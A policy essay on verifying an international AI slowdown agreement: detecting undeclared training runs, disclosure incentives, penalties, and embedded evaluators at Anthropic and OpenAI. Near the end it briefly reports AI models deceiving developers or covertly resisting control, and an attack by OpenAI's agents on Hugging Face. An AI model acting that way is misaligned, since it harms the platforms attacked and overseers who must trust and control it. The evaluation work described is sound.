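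Interviews can give assessors a lead even if nobody intends to report an omission, for example when an engineer says that she spent the spring on a project missing from the declaration. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make unapproved runs "extremely difficult" to conduct unnoticed. That seems plausible for a laboratory that inspectors visit every day, but they would need other evidence to find a laboratory they had never heard of.

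National intelligence agencies can look for sites where undeclared training might happen, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them, as it did in Iraq. Baker and colleagues point out that smaller countries could benefit from this intelligence even without agencies of their own. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each would watch the other for its own reasons.

As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a developer is training, so staff will be less useful as witnesses. However, someone will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

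### When the layers fail together

If six independent layers each have a 30 per cent chance of revealing an undeclared run, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

If all six layers would fail for the same reason, the chance of detecting an undeclared run is only 30 per cent. If the two situations are equally likely, the chance is 59 per cent. The 30 per cent is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often any of these layers would detect such a run.

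Three of the layers could fail together at an unknown site, because it would have no taps, meters or recording chips that report to the assessor. That would leave whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting the run, together they would have a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The real chance may be lower, because all three may depend on the same small group of insiders. Chip records are therefore especially valuable for finding unknown sites, since they come from factories and sellers and can still be useful if every insider stays loyal.

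Layers can also strengthen each other. Baker and colleagues note that interfering with monitoring equipment would require engineers and technicians, who could also become witnesses.

If each layer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a run over a whole year, spread evenly, six independent layers would together have only about a 30 per cent chance of noticing Birch-0 during its 60 days of training. The odds improve if the layers can also find the site during construction, which usually takes much longer than training.

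### What works in late 2026

Governments have used some of these tools for decades, while others are still research projects.

| Tool | Experience so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Long use in arms control | A way to see what a data centre computes |
| Whistleblower rewards and interviews | Use in financial and other regulation | An international programme for AI |
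| Chip records | Checks on US defence exports after sale | A register that includes chips already sold |
| Confidential computing | On sale in some AI chips; small trials | Confidence that it would withstand a hostile state |
| Recomputing samples | Laboratory experiments | A trial on a very large run |
| Compute accounting from power use | Ordinary electricity meters | Reliable conversion from power to FLOP |
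| Taps on all traffic between chips | Designs | Suitable devices and analysis software |
| Chips that need a permit | Designs | Hardware that resists tampering |

*Confidential computing* lets several parties combine secret information inside a protected part of a chip, which runs a program they have all approved and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough for an international agreement. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its rival AMD's protection technologies in 2024. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

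The research field is small. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware. They thought whistleblowing and interviews could provide some assurance fairly soon, but the equipment would need substantial development before governments could rely on it. Their paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

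Interest has grown since then. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya reported on a workshop where about 40 people spent several days planning verification tools for future treaties. He wrote that building the field "is beginning". According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met on 17 May to discuss confidential computing, recomputation, sensors and mathematical proofs. Nobody appears to have publicly tested a combination of these tools at a working frontier data centre that a rival government was trying to verify.

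Some researchers would begin with the verification methods that are nearly ready. A participant in the discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design published online, suggested first checking how models answer users, and auditing finished models until someone can verify training. This order makes sense technically, but in the meantime assessors would learn about an undeclared training run only after it had produced a model.

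*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, says that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether anyone could verify it. On this view, governments that wait for a treaty before paying for verification tools may find that nobody will sign one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from both countries, among others, discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says that the available mechanisms "vary in maturity" and recommends more research and testing that both sides can trust. The paper does not bind either government, but both could use its shared vocabulary in their talks.

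### Cheaper training and scattered chips

Even reliable tools would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose the computing needed to match Birch-0 halves every year. After four years it would fall from 10²⁶ to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of what the Birch site can do in a year. An accounting error that looks harmless today could by then be large enough to hide a model as capable as Birch-0. Faster chips would add to the problem.

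Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could permanently prevent the development of a particular ability this way. They see verification as a means of monitoring the most advanced models, giving governments time to prepare defences before others catch up. Governments that need more time could also limit chip production or expensive experiments with new training methods, but this would considerably hinder ordinary research.

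Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the size of training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Restricting research could slow the progress that makes smaller runs more powerful. But research takes far fewer chips than a frontier training run, so assessors would have to rely more on people than on monitoring power use.

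Distributed training causes a different problem, because no single site has to be large enough to attract attention. Satellite images and inspections become less useful, but chip records and whistleblowers could still help, because the project would need about as many chips as training at one site and possibly more staff. Scher and Thiergart, also writing for MIRI, discuss limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips with slow connections can still run models for users but are poorly suited to training a large model together, so such a limit would reduce the number of sites that assessors need to watch closely.

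### More assurance, fewer secrets

Assessors could reduce many of these uncertainties by collecting more data, but developers and governments would then have to reveal more. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an August essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, that this conflict could prevent an agreement even if the technology keeps improving.

In early 1963, during negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

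Daley thinks monitoring of AI could get stuck in a loop. A country that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increases the first country's fear of espionage. Better analysis makes this worse, because AI that can find an undeclared run in the data can also work out a rival's plans from it.

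Even a small disclosure can reveal a developer's training schedule. Suppose Larkfield must report each week whether any run above the threshold is in progress. A year of answers contains 52 bits of information, far too little to reconstruct a trillion-parameter model, whose weights contain about 16 trillion bits. A rival could still see when Larkfield started Birch-0, when it finished and how long it waited before the next run. An assessor could protect the schedule by publishing only an annual summary, but other countries would then learn of a 60-day run long after it had ended.

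No direct reply to Daley has surfaced, but other authors have answers to parts of his argument. Baker and colleagues rely on systems that, like the sealed computer suggested for Birch-2, release very little, such as a single pass or fail. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea to random checks. The developer keeps records and commits to them in advance. The assessor later picks some at random, and the developer enters them into a secure system that reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose. Baker and colleagues also mention AI auditors whose memory the parties could erase, and a proposal from Harack and colleagues to isolate volunteer human auditors.

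These methods would address the fear that inspectors might steal a model, provided that the equipment works. They address Daley's point about schedules less well, because even a pass-or-fail result reveals something about timing when combined with satellite pictures, hiring records and electricity data. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. He wants designers to measure how much each method reveals, including after repeated questions, and to let the inspected party check what the assessor collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and says that nobody yet knows whether it would work against a determined state. The on-site inspectors that AI Frontiers favours would learn much more than a pass-or-fail result, so that proposal depends on countries already being willing to admit them.

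Daley's argument applies most strongly to checks on what a known site is computing. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an article on arms control, explains that the conflict between transparency and security is more severe in some agreements than in others. Lists of chips and sites reveal much less about a laboratory's methods than job logs do, and they also address the problem of unlisted sites, which recomputation cannot solve. A chip inventory would therefore be a good place for two rivals to start.

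Governments would still worry about giving an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But either superpower could have retaliated if the other had attacked. Iran had no such protection for its declared enrichment plants, and most countries with large data centres would not have it either.

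## Which rules would give a state or developer reason to declare everything?

A chip inventory or a good informant makes an assessor more likely to find a hidden model, but the state or developer still decides whether to take the risk. That decision depends partly on what the assessor would conclude from an omission. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s for sellers and company managers.

### When silence gives the answer away

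In 1981 Sanford Grossman, writing about product warranties, and Paul Milgrom, writing about salespeople, each showed that sellers gain nothing by keeping quiet about quality if buyers know the sellers have proof of it.

Suppose every developer has one unreleased lineage, with danger scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can hide its score but not fake it. If the assessor treats an undeclared lineage as average, at 50, every developer with a lower score does better by declaring. The undeclared lineages then average 75, so developers with scores between 50 and 75 declare too. The average rises to 87.5, and this process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only the most dangerous lineage is undeclared.

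Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early. He was studying company managers, whose investors often cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Suppose that half the developers in the example have no unreleased lineage, and count them as scoring zero. Let *x* be the score at which developers stop declaring, as a fraction of 100. Unravelling stops when *x* equals the average score of everyone who is silent:

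*x* = (1 − *x*²) / (2(2 − *x*))

The solution is 2 − √3, or about 0.27. The assessor therefore gives a silent developer a score of 27, and any developer whose hidden lineage scores higher prefers to stay silent. The assessor cannot distinguish a developer hiding a lineage that scores 90 from one with no hidden lineage.

A capability trigger depends on whether a lineage is above or below a threshold. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 developers have a second lineage, as Larkfield does, and that 200 of those lineages are above the threshold. If only the 300 below it are declared, 700 developers are silent, and the chance that any one of them is hiding a triggering lineage is 200/700, or 29 per cent. If the assessor knew which developers had a second lineage, it could ignore the 500 without one, and silence from any of the others would always mean a triggering lineage.

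Some harmless developers will also stay silent to protect trade secrets. If half of them do, the assessor that knows which developers have a second lineage faces 350 silent ones, 200 of them over the trigger.

| | All 300 harmless lineages declared | Only 150 declared |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor does not know who has a second lineage | 200/700 = 29% | 200/850 = 24% |
| Assessor knows | 200/200 = 100% | 200/350 = 57% |

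Proof that a lineage exists raises the figure from 24 to 57 per cent. A confidential channel that persuaded the other 150 developers to declare would then add 43 points, more than the proof does. Without that proof, the channel would raise the figure only from 24 to 29 per cent, because offenders who stayed silent could still pass for firms with nothing to declare.

### A private account and a public one

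Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what a confidential channel can add. The company wrote a public version and a private one, which it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

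Neither version was necessarily false, but the public one would have made a reader more confident that Anthropic was below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

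METR could publish that conclusion but not all the reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap. That is a good reason, and it would apply to much of what an international assessor collected.

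US proposals already include confidential reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. It would also require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. ARI, a US advocacy group, proposes quarterly confidential disclosures about automated AI research, with any material change reported within four business days. Under both proposals, the reports would go to the US government. An international assessor would have to keep the same information from its own member states, some of which would be the developer's rivals. Harmless developers would declare only if they believed it could do so.

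### What hiding has to cost

Developers with a triggering lineage will not declare it for the sake of confidentiality, because declaring means a halt. For them, hiding pays when

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from keeping the model, *p* the chance of detection and *L* the loss if caught.

Suppose a halt to Birch would cost Larkfield $10 billion, and the assessor has a 20 per cent chance of finding Birch if Larkfield hides it. Declaring is then cheaper on average only if discovery would cost Larkfield more than $50 billion. The halt that follows discovery accounts for $10 billion of that, so the additional penalty would have to exceed $40 billion. If the halt were the only consequence of discovery, there would be no deterrent, because hiding Birch would give Larkfield an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a halt it would face anyway by declaring.

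Existing fines are far smaller. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. Lawmakers did not set either figure to enforce a halt.

It is probably easier to raise *p* than to collect $40 billion. If the assessor has a 20 per cent chance of finding an omission each year and old omissions still count, the chance of finding it within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, and the loss needed to deter it falls to about $20 billion. This supports keeping records for a long time and setting no time limit on penalties. These rules work less well against a developer that expects a three-year lead to be worth more than anything it could lose later.

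Negotiators could also reduce *G*. A halt would cost Larkfield less if its competitors had to stop at the same score, or if it could keep using a declared model under supervision for defensive work. If that cut the cost from $10 billion to $4 billion, the necessary loss at a 20 per cent chance of detection would fall from $50 billion to $20 billion.

Large penalties are dangerous when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose 10 of 100 parties are hiding something, and the assessor's checks flag 20 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the honest ones. On average, the checks flag 2 offenders and 1.8 honest parties, so almost half of the accusations are wrong. A penalty of tens of billions should therefore require finding the model or direct evidence of it, because honest parties would not stay in an agreement that could ruin them on the basis of a meter reading alone.

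### Who chooses, signs and corrects

Letting the assessor choose which declared lineages and checkpoints to test carries little risk of false accusation, because the rule only determines what gets tested. But a developer that can no longer offer Birch-0 in place of Birch-1 has more reason to leave Birch off the list altogether, so the rule needs to be paired with others that keep the list complete.

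One such rule would require a named official to certify that the list of models is complete and that he or she has asked every unit that trains them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron, similarly makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully can bring twenty. At Larkfield, the certifying official would probably want a signature from the head of each team first. The head of the Birch team would then have to lie in writing or refuse to sign, and someone who refused could later tell assessors why.

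The penalty for signing a false certificate should apply only if the signer knew it was false, since an official may honestly miss a model in a newly acquired subsidiary. The certificate would be a much weaker deterrent for governments, because a defence ministry official who signed a false list on orders would not expect to face a court at home.

A fixed period for penalty-free corrections should give a company enough time to search its own records, perhaps six months from its first declaration. It should end as soon as the assessor asks about a particular system. Otherwise Larkfield could wait for questions before amending its list, as Syria did. If it expected to learn of half of all inquiries in time to amend, its chance of punishment would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, and the loss needed to deter it would double to $100 billion.

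After the correction period ends, a state or developer that volunteers a correction should still face a lighter penalty than one whose omission is discovered. Otherwise a developer that regretted an omission would have reason to keep hiding it. Competition authorities have used leniency in this way for decades. The US Department of Justice offers it to the first member of a cartel that confesses, so each member has reason to worry that another will confess first. A secret training run may involve a cloud company or a data-centre owner as well as the developer, and an agreement could offer leniency to whichever reported it first. A new government or a new owner would need a fresh correction period, since it may only then learn what its predecessor left out.

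### Gaps and undeclared systems

Another rule would count an unexplained gap in the records against the party that kept them, which courts call an adverse inference. US federal courts may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. That condition would suit an AI agreement, since a gap like the unexplained chip-hours at the Birch site may be due to inefficient software alone.

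Among the 1,000 developers, an assessor that presumed guilt from silence alone would be wrong about 500 of the 700 silent ones. If it applied the presumption only to developers known to have a second lineage, it would be wrong about none of them, or about 150 of 350 if some were protecting trade secrets. The presumption should therefore apply to something specific, such as a batch of chips or a missing checkpoint. The assessor should first ask for an explanation and then for a visit, and count the gap against the party only if the party refused both or had deliberately destroyed the records.

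A stricter agreement could treat any undeclared system as over the trigger, so that its owner would have to stop using it as soon as the assessor found it. This rule would do little to deter Larkfield from hiding Birch-1, which scores 70 and which Larkfield would have to stop using anyway. It would give developers with harmless models a reason to declare them, since they could otherwise omit them without penalty. If it persuaded the 150 secretive developers to declare, fewer innocent firms would remain among those hiding systems, and the offenders would be easier to find.

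This rule would also punish carelessness. A bank that used a model from a forgotten subsidiary could immediately lose access to it, even if the model scored only 20. A sensible version would make the presumption temporary, with a test within, for example, 30 days, and exempt models below the listing threshold.

The danger is greater with governments, because they may withdraw from the agreement. Fifteen days after the IAEA's Board demanded access to two sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state might well leave an AI agreement if it were ordered to switch off a military model before anyone had tested it.

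### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The nearest thing to a trial of these rules is a voluntary one inside American companies. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory and have continuing access to its training systems. Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express that agreed checks would begin when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment with "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

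Evaluators argue that they should be present during development because a visit just before release comes too late. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

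Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it said that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish.

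OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their scopes differ a good deal:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist control, over four months | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
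| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks from December | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI decides which systems each evaluator sees. METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints within the run OpenAI selected, which gives it some of the freedom an assessor would have with a checkpoint log. OpenAI also deserves credit for selecting its largest run, since a company hoping for an easy result could have offered a smaller one. But if Larkfield made the same arrangement, its evaluator could examine Birch checkpoints only after Larkfield had named Birch. No reported term requires either company to give evaluators a complete list of its models.

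The limit on Transluce is the most problematic for public knowledge of undeclared systems. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only on released models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Under those terms, an evaluator could test Birch-1 but publish results only on Alder.

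Other conditions make silence more informative. Transluce will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, but that it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm. Readers then know that evidence exists and that the company withheld it. Unravelling depends on that knowledge, although a company will sometimes decline only to protect a trade secret. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data were unfavourable, according to *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News).

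Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Such access matters because evaluators often learn of unlisted projects from passing remarks. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to start them, but judged that they did not meet the pledge.

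Payment is a separate problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot.

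None of OpenAI's four evaluators was known to have published findings from the pilots by the end of November. METR's November study of Anthropic is the fullest outside look so far at unreleased models, but McCandlish said that it began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and learned of three models whose training had ended between July and October, and one from 2022 that Anthropic had never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that METR knew the models only by codenames such as "Model 3", which differed from Anthropic's internal ones.

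The codenames protected Anthropic's confidential information, but they would be a weakness in a declaration. If a former employee later mentioned an unreleased model by its internal name, METR could not tell from the name whether that model had already been declared. Giving the assessor a fingerprint of each model's weights would resolve this.

### What would keep a state in the agreement

A state can leave a treaty more easily than a company can withdraw from the laws of the country where it works, so no treaty penalty can be worse for a state than leaving. If membership is worth $30 billion to a government and the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the agreement can deter it only from hiding models worth less than $6 billion to it.

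The value of membership is therefore as important as the fines. India opened some of its reactors to inspectors in return for foreign reactors and fuel, and an AI agreement could offer declared sites access to advanced chips. Amodei's essay, by contrast, combines its proposed slowdown with a call to block chip sales to China, as Zhao pointed out. Zhao expected Beijing to weigh the proposal's competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. A country that cannot buy the chips even as a member has less to lose by leaving the agreement.

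*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. The governance audit would be a natural place to check a certificate of completeness. Governments would accept such a network more readily if each institute mainly examined its own country's developers, but rival governments would then trust the results less. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre that compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

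The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on Just Security on 18 November, that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If the law regulated this process from the start of a training run, Larkfield would break it by concealing Birch-0 on the first day, and prosecutors would not have to prove what the model could do.

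An auditor of the process would still need to know that it existed. National authorities would also be responsible for enforcement. They could act against Larkfield over Birch-1 but would be less likely to act over Birch-2, which their own government had ordered.
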